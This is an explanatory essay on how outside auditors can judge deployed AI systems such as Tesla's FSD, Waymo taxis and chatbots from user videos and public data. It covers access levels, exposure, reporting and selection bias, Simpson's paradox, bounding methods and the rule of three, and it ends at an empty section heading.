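# Auditing deployed AI systems from publicly observable behavior

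## What an outside auditor can see and what it is meant to show

Auditing a deployed AI system from publicly observable behavior means trying to judge how the system behaves, and how much harm it does, from evidence that people outside the company can gather. Only the companies that run driving systems, chatbots and coding agents can inspect the inner workings of those systems, but outsiders can collect drivers' videos, read conversations that users post, or question a chatbot and record its answers.

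Suppose a car owner films every drive on which the car steers and brakes for itself. Last year's videos showed the car drifting over lane lines and hesitating at junctions. Since a software update, the videos have shown fewer of these mistakes, which raises the question of whether the car is safer.

Even entirely honest videos can leave open whether the system has become safer. The owner may have driven less this year, or on easier roads, or learned to take the wheel sooner. "Safer" could also mean fewer mistakes, or fewer crashes, or fewer injuries than if the owner had driven without the system, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

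### Audits, auditors and deployed systems

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define an audit as a systematic evaluation of a system, often against predetermined criteria, and sort auditors by their relationship to the audited organization. Internal auditors belong to the organization, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors, who can be regulators, journalists or non-profits, do neither. An outside auditor is a third party without the cooperation or internal data of the operator (the company running the system). A regulator who can demand crash records is therefore a third party but not an outside auditor.

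Some researchers would not call an outsider's work an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that by convention oversight by journalists, academics and non-profits does not count as one, though it credits such oversight with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work with deep access to non-public information, and uses "assessment" as the wider term. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) uses "algorithm audit" more loosely, for the method of repeatedly querying a system and drawing conclusions from its output, which needs nobody's permission.

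Brundage and colleagues define deployment as making a system available for direct, economically relevant use, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. Internal use leaves no public traces, so an outside auditor cannot observe systems that a developer keeps for internal work. A system also includes more than the trained model. A chatbot, for example, combines a model with instructions, filters and tools, and a change to any of these can change its answers.

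Operators keep private most of what an auditor would like to see, including logs of each drive or conversation, model weights, and internal test results that show where the company itself found failures. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds, so anyone who copies them has the core of the product. Logs contain customers' journeys and private conversations. Test results can help an attacker, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for this reason. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) calls such concerns "justifiable" but adds that they can also give developers a motive to evade scrutiny. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether a developer is withholding information because of these concerns or to evade scrutiny.

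Even mandatory disclosure leaves gaps. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lets them request confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. The version is especially important for comparing last year's software with this year's.

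### Watching, querying and getting inside

In passive observation, an outside auditor records what a system does in ordinary use, without choosing its inputs. The auditor decides which records to collect and what to count as a mistake, but does not control traffic, weather or users' questions. Other people decide what to film or post, so the records are prone to selection bias, meaning that recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. The advantage is that the auditor sees the system under real conditions, including situations that no tester would have thought of. Metaxa and colleagues point out that online algorithms often change without notice, and that no record remains of what users saw. An auditor therefore cannot go back and observe behavior that nobody recorded at the time.

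Black-box access means that the auditor can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see inside the system. Anyone with a chatbot account has it. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the components. The auditor can send the same question a hundred times, or change one word and hold the rest fixed. The auditor also knows exactly how many questions were sent, which passive observers often don't. But the auditor cannot so easily reproduce the mix of questions that real users ask. If a chatbot fails on 2% of an auditor's questions, its failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower or far higher, depending on how hard those questions were.

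An outside auditor can control only some of the conditions a driverless car responds to. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination but not what happens on the way, such as a cyclist swerving into the road. An auditor who buys a car can stage that encounter on a closed track but can hardly reproduce a year of city traffic there.

The remaining position is access that the operator or the law grants. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several grades of it:

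- Grey-box access reveals some internals, such as the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs.
- White-box access opens the whole system, including the weights, and lets the auditor train the model further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the information around the system, such as documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

Deployment details may matter more than the weights for questions about safety in use, because they can include how much people used the system and which version they had.

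How much control such access gives an auditor depends on its terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant it through custom contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Some access and audits are instead provided for by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to the data and systems of online platforms, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor before employers may use automated hiring tools. These arrangements are still exceptions in AI, where most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access can ever be enough for a rigorous audit.

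### Exposure and the five types of claim

A count of mistakes means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use in which a mistake could have happened. Suppose the car owner's videos show 12 mistakes in 600 miles last year and 8 in 200 miles this year. The rate has doubled from 2 to 4 mistakes per 100 miles, even though the count has fallen by a third.

The unit of exposure has to suit the event being counted. If the worry is that a car drives past stopped school buses, the right unit is encounters with stopped buses, because miles driven where there are none give the car no chance to make that error. For a chatbot, it might be all conversations, or only those in which somebody asks about medication. Public data often lack any such figure. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. *Agency Information Collection Activities*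 (2026) describes the agency's crash reports as an early-warning mechanism, which NHTSA did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

Using the concept of exposure, we can separate five claims that people often conflate when they call a system safe or unsafe. The examples below are invented.

| Type of claim | Driving | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The car ran a red light at least once. | The chatbot gave a wrong drug dose at least once. |
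| Rate | The car runs one red light in every 10,000 it meets. | The chatbot gives a wrong dose in one of every 200 conversations about dosage. |
| Change | The car runs fewer red lights per 10,000 with this year's software than with last year's. | Wrong doses are rarer in the May version than in the March version. |
| Causal | The new software produced the fall; easier routes did not. | A new filter on medical answers produced the fall. |
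| Overall safety | Drivers who use the system injure fewer people than they would without it. | People who ask the chatbot about medicines come to less harm than if they had used a search engine. |

One authentic record, such as a video clip, is enough to show that a system did something, however unusual the behavior, provided there is some assurance that the system was in control at the time. The same record can refute a company's claim that its system never does such a thing. A lack of clips, however, does not establish that nothing happened.

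To claim a failure rate, an auditor needs the number of chances the system had to fail and a count of failures that is either complete or incomplete to a known degree. A hundred clips of cars running red lights could mean one failure in a thousand lights or one in ten million. The rate also applies only to the kind of driving it was measured on, so data from one owner's commute in a dry suburb gives a rate for that commute.

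To support a claim of change, the auditor needs two comparable rates. The auditor can sometimes compare them without knowing how many mistakes went unrecorded, provided that the share recorded stayed the same. If the owner filmed half of all mistakes in both years, both rates come out at half their true value, but the ratio between them is right. A constant share is hard to assume if the owner has grown bored with filming or has started filming only the impressive drives. The auditor must also know which version was running when, and consider whether the difference is larger than chance alone would produce.

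To support a causal claim, an auditor must also rule out whatever else changed in the meantime. Perhaps winter turned to spring, or the car's owner learned which junction it handles badly and now avoids it. Nobody can replay the same junction with last year's software and the same traffic. With a chatbot, black-box access helps a good deal. If the old and new versions are both still available, an auditor can put identical questions to each on the same day and attribute a consistent difference to the version, but can't tell which part of the version is responsible. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access does not let an auditor study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system, so an auditor with only that access could not establish the claim about the medical filter in the table.

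The claim about overall safety is broader still, because it covers every kind of harm and compares the total with a stated alternative. An update could make the car run fewer red lights but also brake hard for shadows, so that other drivers hit it from behind. An auditor who counts only red lights would report an improvement. The choice of alternative can also reverse the verdict, since a new version may be safer than its predecessor but more dangerous than the same driver with the system off. The question about the owner's car is about overall safety, and the clips alone show only that certain events happened.

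### Who is driving

The car in the example has a person at the wheel, and this affects every type of claim. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary and defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Two of these levels matter most for outside auditing.

A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road, supervises the system and takes over when necessary. The human still counts as the driver, even when not steering or using the pedals. A Level 4 driverless system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a particular city or type of road, so anyone on board is a passenger. If something fails, the system brings the car to a safe state by itself.

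A bystander cannot reliably tell a Level 2 car from a Level 4 car. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured," that they express what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and that no complete set of tests could verify them. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver sits in it ready to intervene, and a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its owner falls asleep.

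With a driverless system, a crash or near miss reflects what the system did in the traffic it met. With driver assistance, the outcome depends on both the system and the driver. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and its driver catches 99 of them, which leaves one crash. An update halves the errors to 50, but the driver now trusts the car more, pays less attention and catches only 47, which leaves three crashes. The software has improved and videos show fewer mistakes, but the road has become more dangerous. Conversely, a more attentive driver can reduce crashes even if the software hasn't changed. The driver also decides where to switch the system on, which affects the conditions it is exposed to.

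Because crashes are rare, auditors of supervised systems often count disengagements instead. A disengagement is the moment when the driver or the system ends automated driving, and it is "critical" if safety was the reason. Many disengagements are not critical, since drivers also take over to park, to avoid holding up the car behind, or because they are nervous. Auditors also can't be sure whether a takeover was necessary, because nobody finds out what the car would have done next.

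California has used the term "disengagement" inconsistently. For years the state required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements annually. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited the term to cases in which the technology detected a failure or safety required somebody to end automated driving. Companies had to report who or what initiated each one (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode, so the reports contained both a count and a measure of exposure. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since dropped the requirement. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones,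 which is broader than the rule's wording.

Companies must now report takeovers in which a test driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This category is narrower, though it arguably excludes takeovers made because a system that was working properly misjudged a cyclist. Defining which takeovers count is even harder for an outside auditor using an owner's trip log, because the owner alone decides, often afterward, which ones were critical.

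## How user-recorded data misrepresent a system

A video or trip log reaches an outside auditor only if someone bought the product, switched it on for that trip, kept the recording and published it. The platform must also have left it online, and the auditor's search must have found it. Any of these steps can favor failures or smooth trips, and any of them can change between software versions.

### From a trip to a record

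Early owners of a product are often unlike later ones. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, is an example. When Tesla first opened the test version, FSD Beta, to a wider group of customers, it accepted only drivers with a perfect "safety score", according to InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* describes the score as an estimate of how likely a person's driving is to lead to a collision. Only about 1,000 drivers had a perfect score, The Drive reported, citing Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. By late November 2022, anyone in North America who had bought the software could use it, according to Reuters' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (2022). The group of users is still changing. In the third quarter of 2026, 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America came with FSD, up from 55% a quarter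 earlier, according to Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*.

Careful early drivers can make a driving system look safer or less safe than it is, because they prevent crashes but may also add disengagements by taking the wheel sooner than other people would.

Owners also choose when to switch the system on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) used figures from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of the miles they drove themselves. Such roads have fewer crashes per mile, so this habit makes the system look safer. An owner who switches the system on to test it at a junction where it has failed before creates the opposite bias.

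A dashcam that saves everything records good and bad trips alike, but a person who fills in a log in the evening may leave out the uneventful ones or stop logging altogether. Evidence on how such habits change over time comes from wildlife recording. Knape, Coulson and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal trends in opportunistic citizen science reports across multiple taxa*, examined 18 years of sightings that volunteers had sent to a Swedish website. In the later years, the number of records per observer fell for butterflies, beetles, plants and fungi. After the website merged its separate platforms, records per observer dropped for beetles, plants and fungi, and sightings of these groups came from more densely populated areas. The merger would not have changed where these species live, so at least part of that shift must come from changes in how people reported.

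After recording a drive, an owner still has to decide whether to post it. Frightening clips attract viewers, which encourages owners to post failures, but an owner who admires the company may keep them private. The company can also influence the decision. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) cited reports that FSD testers had signed non-disclosure agreements that allegedly limited their sharing of information that portrayed the system negatively. The agency objected that even limits on public sharing hampered its access to safety information. Under the agreement, as quoted by Electrek, testers were to share "responsibly and selectively" and consider posting fewer videos. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* reported that Tesla later dropped the agreement. If the agreement had kept some failures off the internet, dropping it would make later software look worse than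 earlier software even if both drove equally well.

Moderators may delete a record after it is posted. Deletion tends to remove the most offensive or harmful output, which makes a chatbot look better behaved, as when the operator of the chatbot Grok took down some of its posts. Removing promotional spam has the opposite effect because it leaves fewer flattering examples.

Finally, the way auditors search for videos can skew their sample. YouTube gives researchers no way to draw a random sample of its videos, according to *TubeCensus* (2026), so many rely on keyword searches. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, ran identical searches through YouTube's data interface every five days for 12 weeks, always for videos from the same past dates. In the worst case, the first and last searches shared only about 46% of their videos. The interface returned shorter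 and better-liked videos more consistently, so a search is probably more likely to find a 20-second clip of a dramatic failure than a 40-minute video of an uneventful commute. Auditors can avoid this problem by choosing channels in advance and downloading each one's full list of uploads, which Efstratiou considers workable if the choice of channels is representative.

### When posting changes and the system does not

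Ownership and use determine which trips take place. Recording, posting, moderation and search determine which failures on those trips reach the auditor. Together, these four steps set the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event, once it has happened, ends up in the auditor's dataset. Suppose owners record 80% of failures and post 30% of those recordings, the platform keeps 95% of the posts, and the auditor finds 90% of the remaining posts. The reporting probability is then about 21%. If each of the four shares fell by 15% of its value, the reporting probability would fall by almost half.

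The effect on a comparison between versions follows from a short calculation. Let a version of the software make *N* trips and fail on a share *p* of them, and let *r* be the reporting probability. The auditor receives *N* × *p* × *r* reports of failure. Dividing by the number of trips gives an observed rate of *p* × *r*. For an old version (1) and a new version (2), therefore:

observed ratio = (*p*₂ × *r*₂) / (*p*₁ × *r*₁) = (*p*₂ / *p*₁) × (*r*₂ / *r*₁)

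The observed ratio of failure rates equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of reporting probabilities. If the reporting probability stays the same, the second factor is 1, so the car owner who films half of all mistakes in both years still gets the right ratio. But if failures have not changed and an auditor sees 90% of last year's and 45% of this year's, the auditor will report that they have halved.

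This assumes that the auditor knows how many trips there were. Usually the auditor has only the clips and calculates the share that show a failure. That share also depends on how often owners post ordinary trips. In the following example, the system fails on 1 trip in 100 and owners post 2% of their ordinary trips. Only how often they post after a failure changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
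| Trips | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Trips with a failure | 100 | 100 |
| Failures posted | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Ordinary trips posted | 198 (2%) | 198 (2%) |
| Failures as a share of clips | 20 of 218 (9.2%) | 10 of 208 (4.8%) |

Suppose a driving system fails on 100 of 10,000 trips, and owners post clips of 20% of the failures and 2% of the ordinary trips. Failures then make up 20 of 218 clips, or about 9%. If owners get used to failures and post only 10% of them, the share falls to 4.8%, even though the system hasn't improved. The share also falls to 4.8% if owners still post 20% of failures but become more enthusiastic and post 4% of ordinary trips. A real improvement can also go unnoticed. If the system fails half as often but a news story makes owners twice as likely to post a failure, the share stays at about 9%.

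Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem because they too depend on voluntary reports. Such reports miss about 95% of adverse reactions, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, and publicity changes how many arrive. In a French database, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001, which specialists call the notoriety effect. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes a Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug rise for two years and then decline.

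Reporting does not always follow such a curve, so auditors cannot rely on one to correct for a product's age. *Diverging Safety Signals* compared reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy and found the Weber pattern for only one of them. Auditors have even less reason to expect a standard curve for driving software, which companies update every few weeks or months while the same owners keep using it.

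### Why more clips do not help

It is tempting to think that a big enough collection of clips will average these distortions out. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it won't. He derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average, whether the sample is random or self-selected:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

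Here *f* is the share of the population that the sample contains, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the value of the quantity. For trips, the quantity is 1 for a failure and 0 for an ordinary trip. The population is all trips, the sample is the posted ones, and *ρ* is positive if owners are more likely to post a failure than an ordinary trip.

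The formula follows from definitions. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between being recorded and the quantity of interest, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable such as "recorded" is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). The formula requires only that the recorded values are correct, so it does not cover clips that an auditor misreads or trips on which the human was secretly driving.

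Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, and closer still as the population grows. When people select themselves, nothing does. To express the damage, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same expected squared error. The answer, the effective sample size, is approximately:

*n*(effective) ≈ *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*²

Suppose owners post 1% of all trips and *ρ* is 0.005, a correlation most researchers would dismiss as zero. Then *f* / (1 − *f*) is about 0.0101, *ρ*² is 0.000025, and the clips are about as informative as 400 randomly chosen trips. The result is the same whether the 1% amounts to 10,000 clips or 10 million, because the formula uses the share of trips posted, not the number. The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, in which he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between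 being a Trump voter and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would estimate Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400.

The posting example above is far worse. Its correlation is about 0.12, and its 218 clips estimate the rate about as accurately as one and a half random trips would. A hundred times as many trips would produce 21,800 clips, but the estimate would be no more accurate. The usual margin of error, which covers only random error, would shrink to about 0.4 percentage points around an estimate of 9.2%, when the true rate is 1%. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this effect, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

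Official counts of COVID-19 vaccine doses gave researchers a way to check the accuracy of surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, one by the Census Bureau reached about 75,000 per round, and one by the polling company Ipsos questioned about 1,000 from a carefully recruited panel. By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau survey by 14. The Ipsos survey was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error had included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, meaning its estimate was about as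 accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* found the same pattern in India, where the average error was 37% in the large Facebook survey and 14% in a designed survey about a tenth its size.

The errors in the American surveys grew from only a few percentage points in January 2021, which is the more troubling result for anyone comparing software versions. If the errors had stayed constant, the surveys would have measured the increase in vaccination correctly even though every level was wrong. Because the errors grew, the large surveys also exaggerated the increase.

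Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that they had designed it to detect trends and local outbreaks, not to measure levels. They argued that a biased survey can still detect these if its bias stays constant or changes slowly. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. Even in late March, when the two rankings agreed poorly, it would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did. An effective sample size of 10 or 20 therefore understates how useful the data were.

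They have a point about rankings, and it applies to auditing too. Clips might be enough to identify which kinds of junction cause the most trouble, even if they cannot give a failure rate. Their evidence on trends is weaker. They report that survey estimates and official figures rose together within most states, with a rank correlation above 0.8. But the share of people who have had a vaccine can hardly fall, so almost any survey taken during the campaign would have risen too. To judge whether software has improved, and by how much, an auditor needs to know the size of the change, which the survey got wrong.

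Meng points out that nobody can estimate *ρ* from the sample itself, because it contains only people who responded. Estimating it requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result or a count of vaccine doses. The survey researchers had such benchmarks and could learn how wrong their estimates were. An auditor of driving systems usually cannot, because no public count of all FSD failures exists.

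### Changing users, and records that exist because something happened

Even complete reporting does not make a comparison fair if the users change. In this invented example, owners report every trip and every failure.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| City owners | 400 failures in 8,000 trips (5%) | 120 failures in 2,000 trips (6%) |
| Suburban owners | 20 failures in 2,000 trips (1%) | 96 failures in 8,000 trips (1.2%) |
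| All owners | 420 failures in 10,000 trips (4.2%) | 216 failures in 10,000 trips (2.2%) |

The new version is worse in both the city and the suburbs, yet the overall failure rate has nearly halved because suburban owners now make most of the trips. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. If each group made half the trips under both versions, the rates would be 3% for the old software and 3.6% for the new. Tesla widened access to FSD Beta while releasing new versions, so totals from that period combine the effects of both changes.

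The mix of roads can account for much of an apparent safety benefit. Tesla's reports implied that its cars crashed 43% less often per mile with Autopilot on than with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In a large study of American drivers, however, cars crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. When Goodall used that ratio to recalculate both rates for the same mix of roads, the advantage shrank to 10%. Driver age also mattered, since adjusting for the ages of Tesla owners would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11%.

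A different problem arises when a record exists only because something noteworthy happened. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* points out that death certificates contain no information on the living, so links between diseases among the dead can be stronger than in the population, or reversed. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes the same distortion in studies restricted to people who were in the hospital, had taken a test or had volunteered. This distortion, called collider bias, occurs when two things both affect whether a case enters the data and the researcher looks only at cases that did.

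Suppose a driving system fails on 1% of trips, whether or not it is raining. Owners post 20% of trips that involve rain, a failure, or both, because these make good viewing, and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 trips, 1,000 are in rain, and these yield 200 clips, 2 of which show a failure. The 9,000 dry trips yield about 196 clips, 18 of which show a failure. Failures make up 1% of the rainy clips and 9% of the dry ones, so the system appears to drive much better in the rain.

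Collections that contain only failures can lead to a related mistake. If 30 of 100 failures happened at junctions with the old software and 30 of 50 with the new, over equal numbers of trips, the share at junctions has doubled even though the system is no worse there. The share rose because failures elsewhere fell from 70 to 20. An auditor who doesn't know the number of trips could easily report that the system has become worse at junctions.

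### What each correction has to assume

The simplest correction is to follow the same owners from one version to the next. This removes fixed differences between owners, such as living in a city, which account for much of the Simpson problem. An auditor can do this with a public log, such as the tracker that Tesla owners run, only if it links trips to contributors. The comparison also assumes that each owner's routes, supervision and reporting habits stay the same. That is more plausible over a few weeks on either side of an update, but such a short period contains few failures. Habits are also likely to change around an update, because owners may go out to film a new version the day it arrives. Owners who stop using the system after a bad experience drop out of the comparison, leaving only the satisfied ones. If owners share odometer readings, an auditor can partly check whether their habits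 have changed. When recorded miles fall as a share of all miles driven, owners are either recording less or using the system less.

Reweighting keeps all the users but gives more weight to those the data underrepresent. If city trips make up 20% of the clips but 50% of all trips, each city clip counts for more. This requires figures for the whole population, which outsiders often have to take from other studies. Goodall took the road mix from a study of 28 cars and the ages of Tesla owners from a survey of 424 people. Reweighting also assumes that within each group the posted trips resemble the unposted ones, so weighting for city driving does not correct the bias if city owners post mainly their failures.

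That assumption fails easily in polling. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by education, race, age and sex, but the estimate was still off by 14 percentage points. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a poll on the 2024 US presidential election whose respondents had been matched to the population. Its estimates of Trump's vote were within the expected error in small states such as Vermont, but off by more than 10 standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. Analysts who reweight data often also report an effective sample size, which readers may confuse with Meng's. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the usual version accounts for the extra random variation caused by unequal weights but not for any remaining selection bias.

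An auditor can also work out the full range of failure rates consistent with the data, instead of correcting the estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied it early in the pandemic. In Illinois only about 0.5% of people had taken a test, so without assumptions about the other 99.5% the infection rate could have been almost anything. Manski and Molinari assumed only that people who took a test were at least as likely to have the virus as people who didn't, which was reasonable when tests went mainly to those with symptoms. That narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%. The range was still wide largely because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong.

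The same method works on the posting example. Before the change, 218 of 10,000 trips reached the auditor, and 20 of them showed failures. If no unposted trip involved a failure, the rate was 0.2%. If all of them did, it was 98%. If we assume that posted trips are at least as likely to show a failure as unposted ones, the upper limit falls to 9.2%, the share of posted trips that showed failures. After the change, the range under the same assumption is 0.1% to 4.8%. Both ranges contain the true rate of 1%, but the new software's failure rate could be anywhere from 1/92 of the old rate to 24 times the old rate. The assumption is doubtful wherever fans, or people bound by a non-disclosure agreement, keep failures private. Unposted trips could then be more likely to involve a failure than posted ones, and the upper limit would be too low.

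Another method, capture-recapture, estimates the number of unreported failures by comparing two lists of reported ones. Biologists use it to count animals by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second. Suppose an auditor finds 60 failures in public videos and 40 in written complaints, with 12 appearing in both. The complaints include 12 of the 60 filmed failures, or one in five. If they also include one in five of all failures, there were 200 in total.

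This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Frightening failures probably prompt people both to post and to complain, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 24 matches instead of 12, it would drop to 100. Lists that draw on different groups of people overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) requires two lists to be independent only among cases with the same known characteristics, such as region. An auditor might compare the lists separately for minor and severe failures. More lists can also help, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that if the lists are "irreparably dependent", the total cannot be determined. The auditor also has to recognize when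 a video and a complaint describe the same incident, and no list will include failures that the driver never noticed.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the selection would have to be to produce the whole result. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) gives a formula for a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. The formula covers an unmeasured factor that affects both the outcome and who gets into the study. Suppose the observed ratio is *R*, and the factor's links with the outcome and with selection are equally strong in both groups. Selection can then account for all of *R* only if each link is at least √*R* + √(*R* − √*R*). In one example, a study in Brazil found that the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73 times as high in babies whose mothers had caught the Zika virus. The study missed pregnancies that ended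 early. If Zika had no effect, each link would have to multiply risk or prevalence by at least 16.6 to produce that result, which is implausible.

When one version appears to fail twice as often as another, the threshold is only about 2.2. The formula also assumes that, once the version and the unmeasured factor are taken into account, failing has no further connection with being in the data. When owners post a trip because the system failed, the factor would have to be something like how alarming the trip was, which could be extremely strongly linked to failure. The relation between observed and true ratios gives a simpler test. Changes in reporting could fully explain a tenfold fall in failures per trip only if owners had become ten times less likely to report failures, which an auditor might be able to rule out by interviewing a few dozen of them. The drop in reporting from 20% to 10%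 in the example would be enough to explain a fall of half.

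## How many events a safety claim needs

If every owner recorded and published every trip, selection bias would disappear, but chance would still affect the counts. A car that averages two serious mistakes per 1,000 miles will make none over some stretches of 1,000 miles and four or more over others. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a year could see four mistakes one year and none the next from the same software.

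### Rare events and the rule of three

Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson model. It assumes that an event is equally likely in every mile and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. If *λ* is the average number of events per mile and the car drives *n* miles, the expected count is *λn*, and the probability of exactly *k* events is:

P(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) × (*λn*)^*k* / *k*!

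If the expected number of mistakes is two, the chance of seeing none is about 14%, and so is the chance of seeing four or more. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a count expected to be 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while a count expected to be 4 varies by about 2, or 50%.

An auditor can also use the model to set an upper limit on the event rate when the record shows no events. The probability of no events in *n* miles is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. If the true rate *λ* were above 3/*n*, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. For example, a surgeon who has lost no patients in 100 operations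 can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk of death above about 3%.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area without a crash that caused serious injury or death. Waymo reports this as a 100% reduction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the company's benchmark of 0.22 for human drivers. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1.9 of these crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Waymo would need to drive nearly 14 million miles in Atlanta without such a crash to rule out the human rate. For crashes with any reported injury, 8.6 million miles are enough, because human drivers would have had about 56 at the benchmark rate and Waymo had about 7.

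### How far a fleet would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 of them per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

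They also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. The second distance depends on statistical power, the chance that a study detects an improvement of a given size if it is real.

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
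| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

About 5 billion miles would give a 50% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths. An 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles. These are best-case figures because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. But the death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and official counts miss many injuries and crashes.

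Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the smallest of the figures for deaths. But that smallest figure applies only if there were no deaths and the cars stayed the same throughout. Large improvements take much less driving to detect than the 20% improvement in the table. Waymo's figures for all its cities imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from its benchmark. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, though a poorly matched benchmark could explain some of it.

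### Comparing two versions

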